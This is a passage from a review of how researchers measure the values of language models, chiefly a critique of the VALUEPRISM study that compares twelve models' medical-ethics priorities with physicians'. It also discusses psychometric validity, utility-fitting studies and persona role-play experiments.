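Chandak and colleagues chose $T$ = 0.262 using 500 simulated respondents. They gave each one a known set of priorities summing to 1, generated its choices from the logistic equation, estimated its weights from those choices, and looked for the value of $T$ that best recovered the original priorities. At 0.262, the recovered priorities were very close to the originals. Real respondents may not resemble the simulated ones. The weights in the example add up to 1.4 rather than 1, so the conversion exaggerates them.

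This makes profiles easy to misread. If all four weights in the example doubled, their ratios would stay the same, but autonomy's share would rise from 76% to 96%. A large share can therefore mean either that a respondent puts one value far above the others or that it acts on a moderate preference very consistently.

An even profile is also ambiguous. A respondent that chose at random would have four weights near zero, and one that gave all four principles a large and equal weight would not, but both would have a share of 25% for each principle. Because every share is positive, a principle that the respondent tended to choose against will still appear as a small priority.

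### Steady answers to divisive cases

The models' choices varied little from run to run. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy across the 50 cases was zero, so each gave ten identical answers in at least half the cases. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, did so in at least three-quarters of the cases. Choices were no less stable in cases that involved more principles.

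Physicians were much more divided. In the first version's panel of 20, the median entropy of the answers to a case was 0.88, about the same as a 7 to 3 split. For every model, the correlation between how much the physicians disagreed on a case and how much the model's answers varied was close to zero. Chandak and colleagues see this as a failure to reflect reasonable disagreement, since a model that always gives the same answer hides that many doctors would give the other one.

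The entropy for physicians measures disagreement between people, whereas the entropy for models measures how often a single model contradicts itself. No physician answered the battery twice, so individual physicians might be nearly as consistent as the models.

To check whether the models were responding to the wording, Chandak and colleagues had GPT-5.2 pick out the phrases in each vignette that expressed a value and rewrite them to five degrees, from changing about 20% of the words to all of them. They also wrote versions that reversed a phrase's meaning, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred B. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every version ten times. The table gives the share of answers that differed from the model's majority choice on the original text.

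| Version of the vignette | Answers that differed |
|---|---|
| Identical text | 3% |
| Paraphrased, at any of the five degrees | Under 9% |
| Value phrase reversed | 23% |

The models' choices evidently depended more on the patient's wishes and interests than on how these were worded. However, only one of the three models, GPT-5.2, was among the 12 whose profiles Chandak and colleagues estimated. The models also had to answer in a structured form, which the researchers had avoided in the main experiment because it might change the decision.

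The 23% is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers should have changed. Reversing a phrase alters one consideration among several, and a respondent could reasonably decide that the others still outweigh it. But 77% of answers stayed the same after the patient's wishes or interests were reversed, so some of the models' choices may have depended mainly on other details.

### The profiles

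The table shows the estimated profiles as percentages. The last column is each model's distance from the pooled physicians.

| Respondent | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled physicians | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22.1 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 24.1 | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 44.5 | 0.093 |
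| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 25.6 | 0.094 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 0.095 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1 | 51.9 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 0.108 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1 | 66.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 | 0.128 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 0.149 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8 | 16.1 | 32.0 | 39.1 | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1 | 43.1 | 8.5 | 40.3 | 0.167 |
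| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 0.176 |

The distance is a statistic called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two profiles $P$ and $Q$ with the average $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

$$D(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_v P_v\log_2\frac{P_v}{M_v} + \tfrac12\sum_v Q_v\log_2\frac{Q_v}{M_v},$$

which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that have nothing in common.

Every model gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did. Individual physicians ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%, and six of the 12 models were below that range. Seventeen of the 25 physicians gave autonomy a larger share than any model did.

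To test whether each respondent weighted the four principles unequally, Chandak and colleagues compared the fit of four separate weights with that of a single shared weight. Separate weights fitted significantly better for 10 of the 12 models (the exceptions were Mistral Large and Ernie 4.5 VL) and for 11 of the 25 physicians.

The test treats a model's ten runs of a case as ten separate pieces of evidence, but most of those runs were identical. For a model that never changes its answer, running each case ten times instead of once makes the test statistic ten times larger, although the extra runs add no information about how the model would choose in other cases. Each physician answered only once, so the test was much harder for physicians to pass. The results therefore don't show that the models have firmer priorities than the physicians.

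### Are the models within the physicians' range?

The first version concluded that most models' priorities fell within the range of variation between physicians. To define that range, Chandak and colleagues measured how far each physician's priorities were from the pooled profile of the others, over many random resamplings of the panel. In the revised version, 95% of these distances were below 0.147. Eight models fell within that limit, and Kimi K2, Sonar Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 exceeded it. The first version had treated Kimi K2 as borderline.

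Chandak and colleagues got less reassuring results when they fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates all the profiles together and pulls each one towards its group's average when there is little evidence about it. Under this model, the four outliers each had a probability above 97% of being outside the physicians' range, and another four, including Claude Opus 4.5, each had a probability above 85%. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were more likely to be inside the range than outside it.

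Neither method is clearly right. One makes physicians look more varied than they are, because a physician who answers each case once will sometimes give an answer she wouldn't repeat. The hierarchical method can make their range look too narrow. Chandak and colleagues point out that each physician supplied a tenth as much data as each model, so this method pulls physicians more strongly towards their average. The number of outliers depends on the method, but both put the same two models closest to the physicians.

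The method also affects the physicians' own profile. Their average share for autonomy was 55.8% under the hierarchical model and 43.7% when the researchers pooled the votes. Two other methods, which protect against extreme estimates in small samples, made little difference to the profiles at moderate settings.

Chandak and colleagues then asked whether the models resemble one another, because a hospital that relied on several nearly identical models would get only one point of view. The models' profiles were about as diverse as the physicians', but their recommendations were more alike. Pairs of models agreed on 60% to 92% of the cases, while pairs of physicians agreed on 38% to 82%. Recommendations matter more than profiles to a patient who wants a second opinion, so this higher agreement weakens the evidence that models are as diverse as doctors.

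### What the written reasons add

Chandak and colleagues also looked for values in the models' written explanations of their recommendations, using GPT-4.1 mini to label each sentence with the principles it expressed. On average, an answer mentioned 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides of the dilemma equally. GPT-5.2's low weight for autonomy therefore doesn't mean that it ignored the subject, since a model can mention a patient's wishes and still recommend overriding them.

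Two reviewers checked the labels on about 1,100 sentences, and each judged roughly 86% of the labels correct. The errors included value labels on routine follow-up plans and on general remarks about trust or dignity. The reviewers didn't look for missing labels, so the 86% is probably somewhat too high.

### When physicians tagged the cases again

All of these profiles depend on the tags. In the amputation vignette, both choices arguably violate nonmaleficence, but the battery's rules require one of them to be tagged as neutral. A model that recommends surgery will seem to care less about avoiding harm if the surgery is tagged as the violation, and more if leaving the infection untreated is.

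Chandak and colleagues checked how much this matters by asking physicians to tag the cases again without seeing the original tags. There were 400 tags to assign, one for each choice and principle:

| Result of the second tagging | Tags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A majority agreed with the original | 220 | 55.0% |
| A majority preferred a different tag | 38 | 9.5% |
| No majority | 142 | 35.5% |

They then changed the 38 tags, kept the original tag wherever there was no majority, and re-estimated the profiles from the same choices. The highest-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four principles for only two.

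Some of these changes were to be expected. Grok 4's top two principles were only three percentage points apart, and Gemini 3 Pro's only four, so a small correction could have reversed them. But only four models had leads of less than ten points under the original tags, and the rest led by more than 12. Since six models lost their original top principle, at least two of them must have had leads of more than 12 points.

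The check probably understates the problem, because the original tag was kept whenever no answer won a majority of the physicians, which happened for more than a third of the tags. If the panel had been required to settle those tags too, the resulting profiles might have been even further from the published ones.

The ranking of the models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. The twelve models form 66 pairs, of which 59 kept their order and seven reversed. Kendall's tau, the difference between those two counts divided by the number of pairs, was 0.788. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still closest to the physicians, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still furthest away.

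The distances are more stable because new tags change the profiles of the models and the physicians together. Two respondents who make identical choices get identical profiles whatever the tags are. If a wrong tag makes one appear to value justice, it does the same for the other, and the distance between them remains zero. The distance therefore gives some information about how differently two respondents choose, even when the tags misdescribe their reasons.

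Random errors distorted the results more as they became more frequent. When Chandak and colleagues deleted a random 5% of the tags that weren't already neutral, the shares moved by 2.3 percentage points on average, and tau for the distances was 0.791. When they deleted 30%, the shares moved by 7.5 points and tau fell to 0.55.

This makes the finding about autonomy less secure than the finding that some models differ from the physicians. GPT-5.2's recommendations differ from the panel's under either set of tags, but the explanation that it gives too little weight to autonomy is an interpretation that depends partly on the tags. The revised version lists this dependence among its limitations, which the first version did not.

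Even if the tags are correct, a respondent may be choosing on the basis of something that has no tag. Suppose a model prefers active treatment to waiting. If active treatment usually has the tag "promotes beneficence", the model will get a large weight for beneficence, even if it would recommend the treatment just as readily when it did the patient no good. Five models in the table have a beneficence share above 45%, and their choices alone can't rule out this explanation. A researcher could test it by adding cases in which waiting is best for the patient.

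### Would the weights predict a new case?

A set of weights is more convincing if it predicts choices that the researcher didn't use to estimate it. With 50 cases, the usual test is to estimate the weights from 49, predict the choice in the one left out, and repeat this for every case. Chandak and colleagues don't report such a test. In their appendices, they leave out physicians one at a time to avoid comparing a physician with a profile she contributed to, but they never leave out cases. They also give no figure for how well the weights fit the 50 cases used to estimate them.

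The simulations show that the method can recover the weights of a respondent that chooses by adding up four values, but they don't show that any doctor or language model chooses that way.

The published profiles do allow a rough estimate of how much the weights explain. GPT-5.2 has the largest share for a single principle of any model, with 67.6% for beneficence and only 6.1% for autonomy. Undoing the conversion gives the difference between the two weights:

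$$w_B - w_A = 0.262 \times \ln\frac{67.6}{6.1} \approx 0.63.$$

When one choice promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, the other does the reverse, and both are neutral on the remaining principles, the logistic equation gives log-odds of $2 \times 0.63 = 1.26$, or a 78% chance of choosing beneficence. So a profile that seems to give beneficence 11 times the weight of autonomy still predicts that GPT-5.2 will choose autonomy in about one such case in five.

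GPT-5.2's answers to a given case hardly varied, so these exceptions can't be mostly random. Whether it will choose beneficence or autonomy in one of these cases can't be predicted from the four tags, so its choice must also depend on features of the case that the tags leave out. The weights seem to describe a real but fairly loose tendency across the battery.

A proper test would need a stronger baseline than random guessing. Every pair of models agreed on at least 60% of the cases, so a researcher could beat a coin flip by copying another model's answer, without knowing anything about values. The weights would have to predict choices more accurately than that to show that a model's own priorities explain them.

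The reversed vignettes would also make a good test. When a patient's refusal of a treatment becomes a request for it, the tags for autonomy change and the equation gives a new prediction. If a model's weights predicted which reversals would change its recommendation, that would be much stronger evidence than a good fit to the original cases. GPT-5.2 has already answered both sets, so the test would need only new tags and some arithmetic.

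### Starting from a questionnaire

*Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models on primary care* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) measured models' values separately and then looked for them in the models' choices, much as Page did with people. The study tested Claude 2, Bard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in November 2023. All four are long obsolete, but the design is still a useful contrast to VALUEPRISM.

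Hadar-Shoval and colleagues used a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten broad values. Respondents rate how similar they are to the people in 57 short descriptions. Each model completed the questionnaire 20 times, and the researchers compared its scores with typical scores from 49 cultural groups, comprising more than 53,000 people. All four models scored higher than the typical group on universalism, which is concern for the welfare of everyone. Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 also scored higher on self-direction and lower on power and tradition, whereas GPT-3.5 scored lower on self-direction and higher on power and tradition.

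The models then answered four primary care dilemmas, ten times each. Two set universalism against power, roughly a choice between treating people according to need and considering their status or connections. The other two set self-direction against tradition.

| Dilemma | Option most models chose | Share of all answers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccines | Universalism | 75% | Chose power in 90% of runs |
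| Experimental therapy overseas | Universalism | 95% | No significant difference from the others |
| Dialysis at the end of life | Self-direction | 100% | Same as the others |
| Contraception | Self-direction | 100% | Same as the others |

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues take these results as preliminary evidence that the models' value profiles influenced their recommendations. Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4 did make choices consistent with their questionnaire answers. But any respondent that gave conventional answers to both would show the same consistency, so the results for these three models are little evidence of that influence.

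GPT-3.5 is a better test because its questionnaire scores were unusual. Its high score for power fits its answer about flu vaccines. Given its low score for self-direction and high score for tradition, it should have been more likely than the others to choose tradition, but it chose self-direction in all 20 runs. This doesn't quite contradict the questionnaire, because GPT-3.5 could score lower than most people on self-direction and still rank it above tradition. Even so, the questionnaire matched its distinctive behaviour in only one dilemma out of four.

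Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also asked the models to rate how strongly they recommended each option. The more strongly a model recommended one option, the less strongly it recommended the other. The researchers regard this pattern as a sign of underlying values, but almost any respondent would show it when the two options exclude each other.

### Dilemmas outside medicine

Some researchers have automated the writing of the dilemmas. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, note that the data sets developers use to align models contain few conflicts between values. Their system, ConflictScope, takes any list of values a user supplies, picks two at a time, and generates scenarios in which a model can't fully serve both. A company could use it to check how a model handles conflicts between the values the company cares about, not only the four principles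 of medical ethics.

Using two values at a time also makes the arithmetic simpler. If each option promotes one value, the logistic equation reduces to what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{value } i \text{ over value } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_i - w_j)}}.$$

A simple calculation can test whether one set of weights describes a respondent's choices. Suppose a model favours honesty over loyalty in 70% of scenarios, and loyalty over privacy in 70%. The odds are 7 to 3 each time, and multiplying them gives 49 to 9, so the model should favour honesty over privacy in about 84% of scenarios. If it does so in only half, the weights leave out something important about how it chooses.

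Automatically generated scenarios still depend on labels. A scenario meant to set honesty against loyalty might also involve a risk of harm, and the model might be responding to that. VALUEPRISM's physicians rejected more than half of the drafts they reviewed, which suggests that generated dilemmas need a lot of checking.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing decisions whose features they can measure. Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, gave five commercial models synthetic glucose records for people with type 1 diabetes and asked them to compare the records in pairs. Researchers can calculate from each record how long the patient's glucose was too low or too high, so they can estimate how a model trades one against the other without deciding whether an option "promotes beneficence". The conclusion is narrower, however, because a model's trade-off between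 high and low glucose is weak evidence of what it would recommend to a patient who refuses treatment.

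## Whether a model has values that a battery could measure

Anyone who concludes from 50 recommendations that GPT-5.2 values beneficence is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The model's answers are stable, so another run or another wording would produce much the same answers.
2. They cohere, so the answer to one vignette helps to predict the answers to others.
3. A few values account for this coherence.
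4. The same values operate outside the battery, for example when the model advises a real patient.

A later premise can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A model could give stable and coherent recommendations because it usually prefers active treatment to waiting, without weighing beneficence against autonomy.

Repeated runs and equivalent forms test the first premise, and the results are mixed. The models in Huang's study gave coherent graded ratings, but their yes/no answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Comparisons across cases test the second premise, and testing the fourth requires evidence about conduct. The third premise links a pattern of answers to a claim about values. Much of the evidence on it comes from questionnaires about personality and culture, so that evidence applies to moral vignettes only by analogy.

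### Three accounts of a score

Suppose a model accepts the patient's refusal in 16 of 20 vignettes. One explanation is that a lasting disposition to respect patients' wishes caused this score. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin describes the causal theory of validity behind this explanation. According to this theory, a test measures an attribute only if the respondent has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score, as heat moves the mercury in a thermometer.

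One reason to favour this account is that a single disposition would explain all 16 answers and apply to cases nobody has written yet. Another is that developers try to create such dispositions, for instance by training a model to criticise its own answers against written principles. If the account is right, answers to opposite questions should be consistent, and training that strengthened the disposition should change answers about many kinds of refusal, including kinds the training didn't cover.

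A second account treats the score as a summary of answers that have no single cause. A cost-of-living index is useful in the same way, even though rent, bread and petrol rise for different reasons. Likewise, a model might accept one refusal because the case resembles a famous court ruling, another because the treatment is painful, and a third because "accept" is an agreeable word. This account assumes the least and easily explains why answers vary so much from case to case. If it is right, the score should hold for new vignettes of the same mix but may change if the mix does.

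On the third account, the model writes what a character suggested by the prompt would say. Language models learn from text by many people and can imitate many of them, so the helpful assistant may be just the character that training has made the default. This would explain how the same weights can produce a libertarian's answers and then a bishop's. If so, scores should be stable as long as the role is, and a new role should shift them in the direction that writing about such people would suggest.

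### Factor structure and measurement invariance

Researchers test whether a few hidden traits could explain many answers with factor analysis. It represents a respondent's answers $X$ as

$$X = \lambda W + \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ holds the respondent's level of each trait, $\lambda$ holds the "loadings", which state how strongly each answer depends on each trait, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. The pattern of loadings is the factor structure.

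A battery might contain three vignettes about refusing treatment and three about scarce beds. If respect for autonomy and concern for justice account for the answers, each refusal vignette might load .7 on autonomy and 0 on justice, and each bed vignette 0 on autonomy and .7 on justice. Two refusal vignettes would correlate at $.7 \times .7 = .49$. If the two values are unrelated, a refusal vignette and a bed vignette wouldn't correlate.

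A structure found in people may not exist in models. A test has measurement invariance if the relation between trait and answers is the same in every group:

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w).$$

Invariance means that once a researcher knows a respondent's level of the trait, $w$, learning which group $v$ the respondent belongs to doesn't change the probability of any set of answers $x$. Suppose a doctor and a model respect autonomy equally, but the model is biased towards answering "no". The doctor might score 15 out of 20 and the model 9, and a researcher who assumed invariance would wrongly conclude that the model cares less about autonomy. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues made this assumption when they compared models' questionnaire scores with those of 53,000 people.

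### Do human factors reappear in models?

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 questionnaires about the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. They measured how far each respondent agreed with opposite statements, on a scale where balanced answers score 0 and strongly agreeing with everything scores 4. More than a million people averaged about 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models 1.5. About one person in nine had a stronger bias than GPT-4.

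Sühr and colleagues had each model complete a 60-item questionnaire 100 times, playing a different persona each time. In people, the items form five clear groups, one for each trait. None of the models' answers formed these groups, so Sühr and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire lacks measurement invariance between people and models.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 British adults with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, GPT-4-0612 and GPT-4-0125-preview. One of its two questionnaires covers six personality dimensions. People's answers roughly showed the expected structure, though the formal fit was mediocre. The same analysis gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for the older GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 answered some items identically every time, so factor analysis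 was impossible. A looser, exploratory analysis of GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4 found that the first factor in each consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, which suggests that the items' wording mattered more than their content.

GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on a scale for sadistic cruelty, but it is doubtful that the scale measured cruelty in the model. Across the model's runs, higher cruelty scores went with higher scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of .40), whereas in people they went with lower ones (−.33). Average scores alone would not have shown this difference.

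### Four hundred runs of one model

These failures are weaker evidence against traits in models than they seem. Like Cronbach's alpha, factor analysis relies on differences between respondents, and a stable trait would not vary between runs of the same model. The differences here came from random sampling and the temperature settings, so the analysis could fail whether or not the model had the trait.

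Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would not work if a model were more like one individual than a population. They reply that the dimensions should still be related as theory predicts. But a relation found across people often doesn't hold within one person. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though each typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up.

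Assigning personas to a model creates real variation in its answers, but the resulting factors describe how the model portrays different people. A better way to find traits that distinguish models is to treat each model as one respondent, as Meyer and colleagues did in 2026. They found that models differed mainly in which end of the response scale they tended to choose, which is stronger evidence that questionnaires written for people don't measure the intended traits in models.

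Some evidence supports the other side. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports stronger signs of the expected structure in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions, based on an exploratory factor analysis of 13 models. The paper's main validity checks didn't use conventional factor analysis, which the researchers considered unsuitable for their purpose.

### Validating a test afresh

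Lin argues that a test validated on people has to be validated again for models, because changing the respondent changes what a score could mean. His "dual-validity" framework combines psychometrics and causal inference. Psychometricians judge what a score means using evidence about the test's content, the process that produces the answers, their internal structure, their relations to other measures and the consequences of using the score. Researchers use causal inference to test whether an experimental change produced the observed effect. Studies of models need both because researchers often use the same answer as both a measurement and the outcome of an experiment. If a new prompt raises a model's autonomy score, it may have changed the weight given to autonomy, or only how the model uses the response scale.

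Under the framework, more ambitious claims need more evidence. A researcher who uses a model to sort text needs to show that it sorts accurately and reliably, but one who says the model has a value needs evidence that the value exists in the model and affects its answers. Without that evidence, Lin warns, the researcher may be studying a "measurement phantom", a statistical regularity mistaken for a psychological fact.

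His review also describes better results from tests built for models. Ye and colleagues inferred values from models' free text, and the values largely formed the circle in Schwartz's theory, where compatible values are neighbours and conflicting ones lie opposite. Lee and colleagues added detailed scenarios to a personality test and found sensible relations between traits, such as less agreeable models scoring higher on "dark" traits. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the questionnaires. This is encouraging for vignettes, which are closer to Lee's scenarios than to statements like "I worry about things". But a model could learn from human writing which values go together, so a human-like structure doesn't by itself show that the values cause its answers.

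### Unstable cultural values

Cultural values are a useful comparison because researchers often describe a model as having the outlook of a particular country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this idea on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411, at temperature 0. They gave the models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the option's text instead of its number, often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of format could therefore make a model appear to belong to a different culture.

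The researchers also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest, which is close to the third premise. They grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions of a standard survey, then by smaller sets of dimensions. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping hardly better than chance. This held for both the human data and the models' answers, so it counts against describing any respondent's culture, human or model, with a few numbers.

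Finally, they told the models to answer as people from a given country. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Prompts optimised for the task reduced this to 1.94 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair because each country's answer summarises many people, which tends to bring countries closer together. Still, the result is a problem for a simple version of the character account, because naming a character didn't reliably produce that character's views.

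### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models do have values. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ depends on the gap between the two averages, $d = \mu_x - \mu_y$, and on the combined standard deviation, $s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$:

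$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers chose the averages and variances that best fitted the model's choices. If the average for $x$ is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers also used a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity while it processed a single outcome. When they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including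 in scenarios that weren't part of the training.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in models "in a meaningful sense". Their results are good evidence for the second premise, at least within this kind of test, but much weaker evidence for the third. The fitted model gives each of the 500 outcomes its own utility, so it can describe any consistent ranking, whatever produced it. For example, a program that always preferred the alphabetically first outcome would never produce a cycle. To support the third premise, the researchers would have to show that a few values predict most of the 500 utilities.

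The probe and the training experiment are more relevant to the disposition account, but a probe shows only that a model's activity contains information about its preferences. To show that this information causes the model's choices, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the choices change as predicted. The training experiment did change the model, but it did so by training it on the kind of answers being tested. It therefore shows that a pattern of answers can spread to new questions, but not what produces the pattern.

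### Ten lives for one?

The paper's most striking result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted the utility of saving $N$ people from country $X$ with the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

If $a$ is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is $\exp\big((b_1 - b_2)/a\big)$. A rate of ten to one can come from a large gap $b_1 - b_2$ or from a small $a$, meaning the model is not very sensitive to the number of people saved. With $a = 0.25$, a gap of 0.58 is enough. If the combined standard deviation in the preference formula is 1, such a model would choose Japan about 72% of the time when the numbers are equal. That is a real bias, but "ten lives for one" makes it sound much stronger, because the rate also reflects the model's low sensitivity to the number of people saved.

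Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in pairs. It favoured some countries when it had to lean one way, but when it could answer "No preference", it did so for every pair. They conclude that the way the question is asked largely creates such preferences.

A respondent with a slight bias, or one trained to give respectable answers, would also choose "No preference", so that answer doesn't rule out a bias. Mazeika and colleagues had already said that a model may deny such a bias when asked directly. A test could combine unequal numbers of lives with the neutral option. If GPT-4o really values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should still choose one Japanese life over five American lives. If it chooses the five Americans, the preference it showed when forced to choose was probably just a way of breaking ties.

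*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found less coherence when models estimated how much a described person would pay for things instead of making choices. If a model says the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also say that she would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. No single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. Because these are judgements about someone else's preferences, they don't show that a model's own preferences are incoherent. They are still a reason not to assume that a model whose choices are coherent will also be coherent in another response format.

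Coherent choices also appear in models newer than those of early 2025. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. However, the preferences didn't affect how well the models worked.

The third premise remains unproven. Some models have very consistent preferences within one format, but a consistent ranking need not come from a small set of underlying values. VALUEPRISM's four weights appear to describe only a loose tendency in models' choices. For now, the summary account explains the results with the fewest assumptions.

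### Playing a part

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured how much an assigned role changes a model's moral answers. Fifteen models answered the 30-item questionnaire on moral foundations that Tilburt and colleagues had given to American physicians. Each model answered as each of 100 personas, ten times per question, at temperature 0.1. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5; DeepSeek V3 and V3.1; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite; GPT-4o, 4o Mini, 4.1, 4.1 Mini and 4.1 Nano; Grok 4 and 4 Fast; and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout.

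"Moral robustness" is $R = 1/\bar\sigma$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of a persona's repeated ratings of the same question. "Moral susceptibility", $S$, is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings of a question, averaged over all questions. Ratings run from 0 to 5.

| Model | Robustness ($R$) | Spread between runs ($1/R$) | Spread between personas ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
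| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Robustness measures how repeatable a model's answers are within a role, not how well the model resists the role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust model, but its answers changed between personas about as much as those of most other models. Across the 15 models, the correlation between robustness and the amount of change between personas was −.03.

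Model family accounted for 96% of the variance in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). Costa and colleagues attribute this to post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. They attribute susceptibility, which varied much less, to that earlier learning. Both explanations are plausible, but models from the same family often share data and methods at both stages, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

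For every model, changing the persona moved the ratings more than repeating the question did, as the character account predicts. The shifts could be large; one persona raised the average authority score across all the models from 2.55 (with no persona) to 4.58.

### What a role leaves unchanged

This doesn't show that the default assistant has no values, because the prompt told the models to play a role. A doctor asked to answer as a strict traditionalist would also raise her ratings for authority. Her answers would show that she understands traditionalists but reveal little about her own views.

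The experiment shows that a questionnaire score describes a model together with its prompt. Leaving out the persona is not enough to show what the model is like by default. Without a persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 2.00 for harm, while the other 14 models scored between 3.50 and 5.00. This more likely reflects a problem with its answers than a much weaker concern about suffering.

Personas with no moral content would be a better test. A model told only that it loves hiking has no reason to change its judgement of the feverish woman's refusal, so a large shift would suggest that its default answers are unstable. Khan and colleagues tried something similar when they had models rate job applications as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. The role significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions, though a manager and an applicant might reasonably look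 for different things in an application.

Researchers could also look for traces of a model's default judgements in the roles it plays. If one model gives authority less weight than another by default, and still does so when both play the same conservative judge, then something is carrying over from the default, as the disposition account predicts. Costa and colleagues have published the ratings for each persona, so anyone could make this comparison without running the models again.

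The same question applies to VALUEPRISM, because its standing instruction tells every model that it is an experienced physician. GPT-5.2's 67.6% share for beneficence might describe how GPT-5.2 portrays physicians. A hospital that uses the same instruction may not care about the difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what GPT-5.2 itself values. A researcher could run the 50 cases again with no role, and once more with the model as a patient's advocate. If beneficence came first each time, the physician role couldn't explain the result.

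## Whether answers to hypothetical cases predict conduct

A hospital that wants a language model to manage its surgery bookings might first test the model on vignettes about patients who refuse treatment, to find out how it will behave when a real patient refuses. Predictive validity is the extent to which a test score predicts an outcome outside the test, which psychologists call the criterion. The criterion for a school entrance exam might be later grades. For a set of vignettes, it is what the respondent does in real cases of the same kind.

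A model can answer a set of vignettes the same way every time even if its answers don't predict its conduct at all. It might accept the feverish woman's refusal in every run of the amputation vignette. But when working as a booking assistant, it might reserve an operating theatre for every patient whose surgeon marks the case urgent, even those who have refused surgery, because nothing in the booking task draws attention to the refusal.

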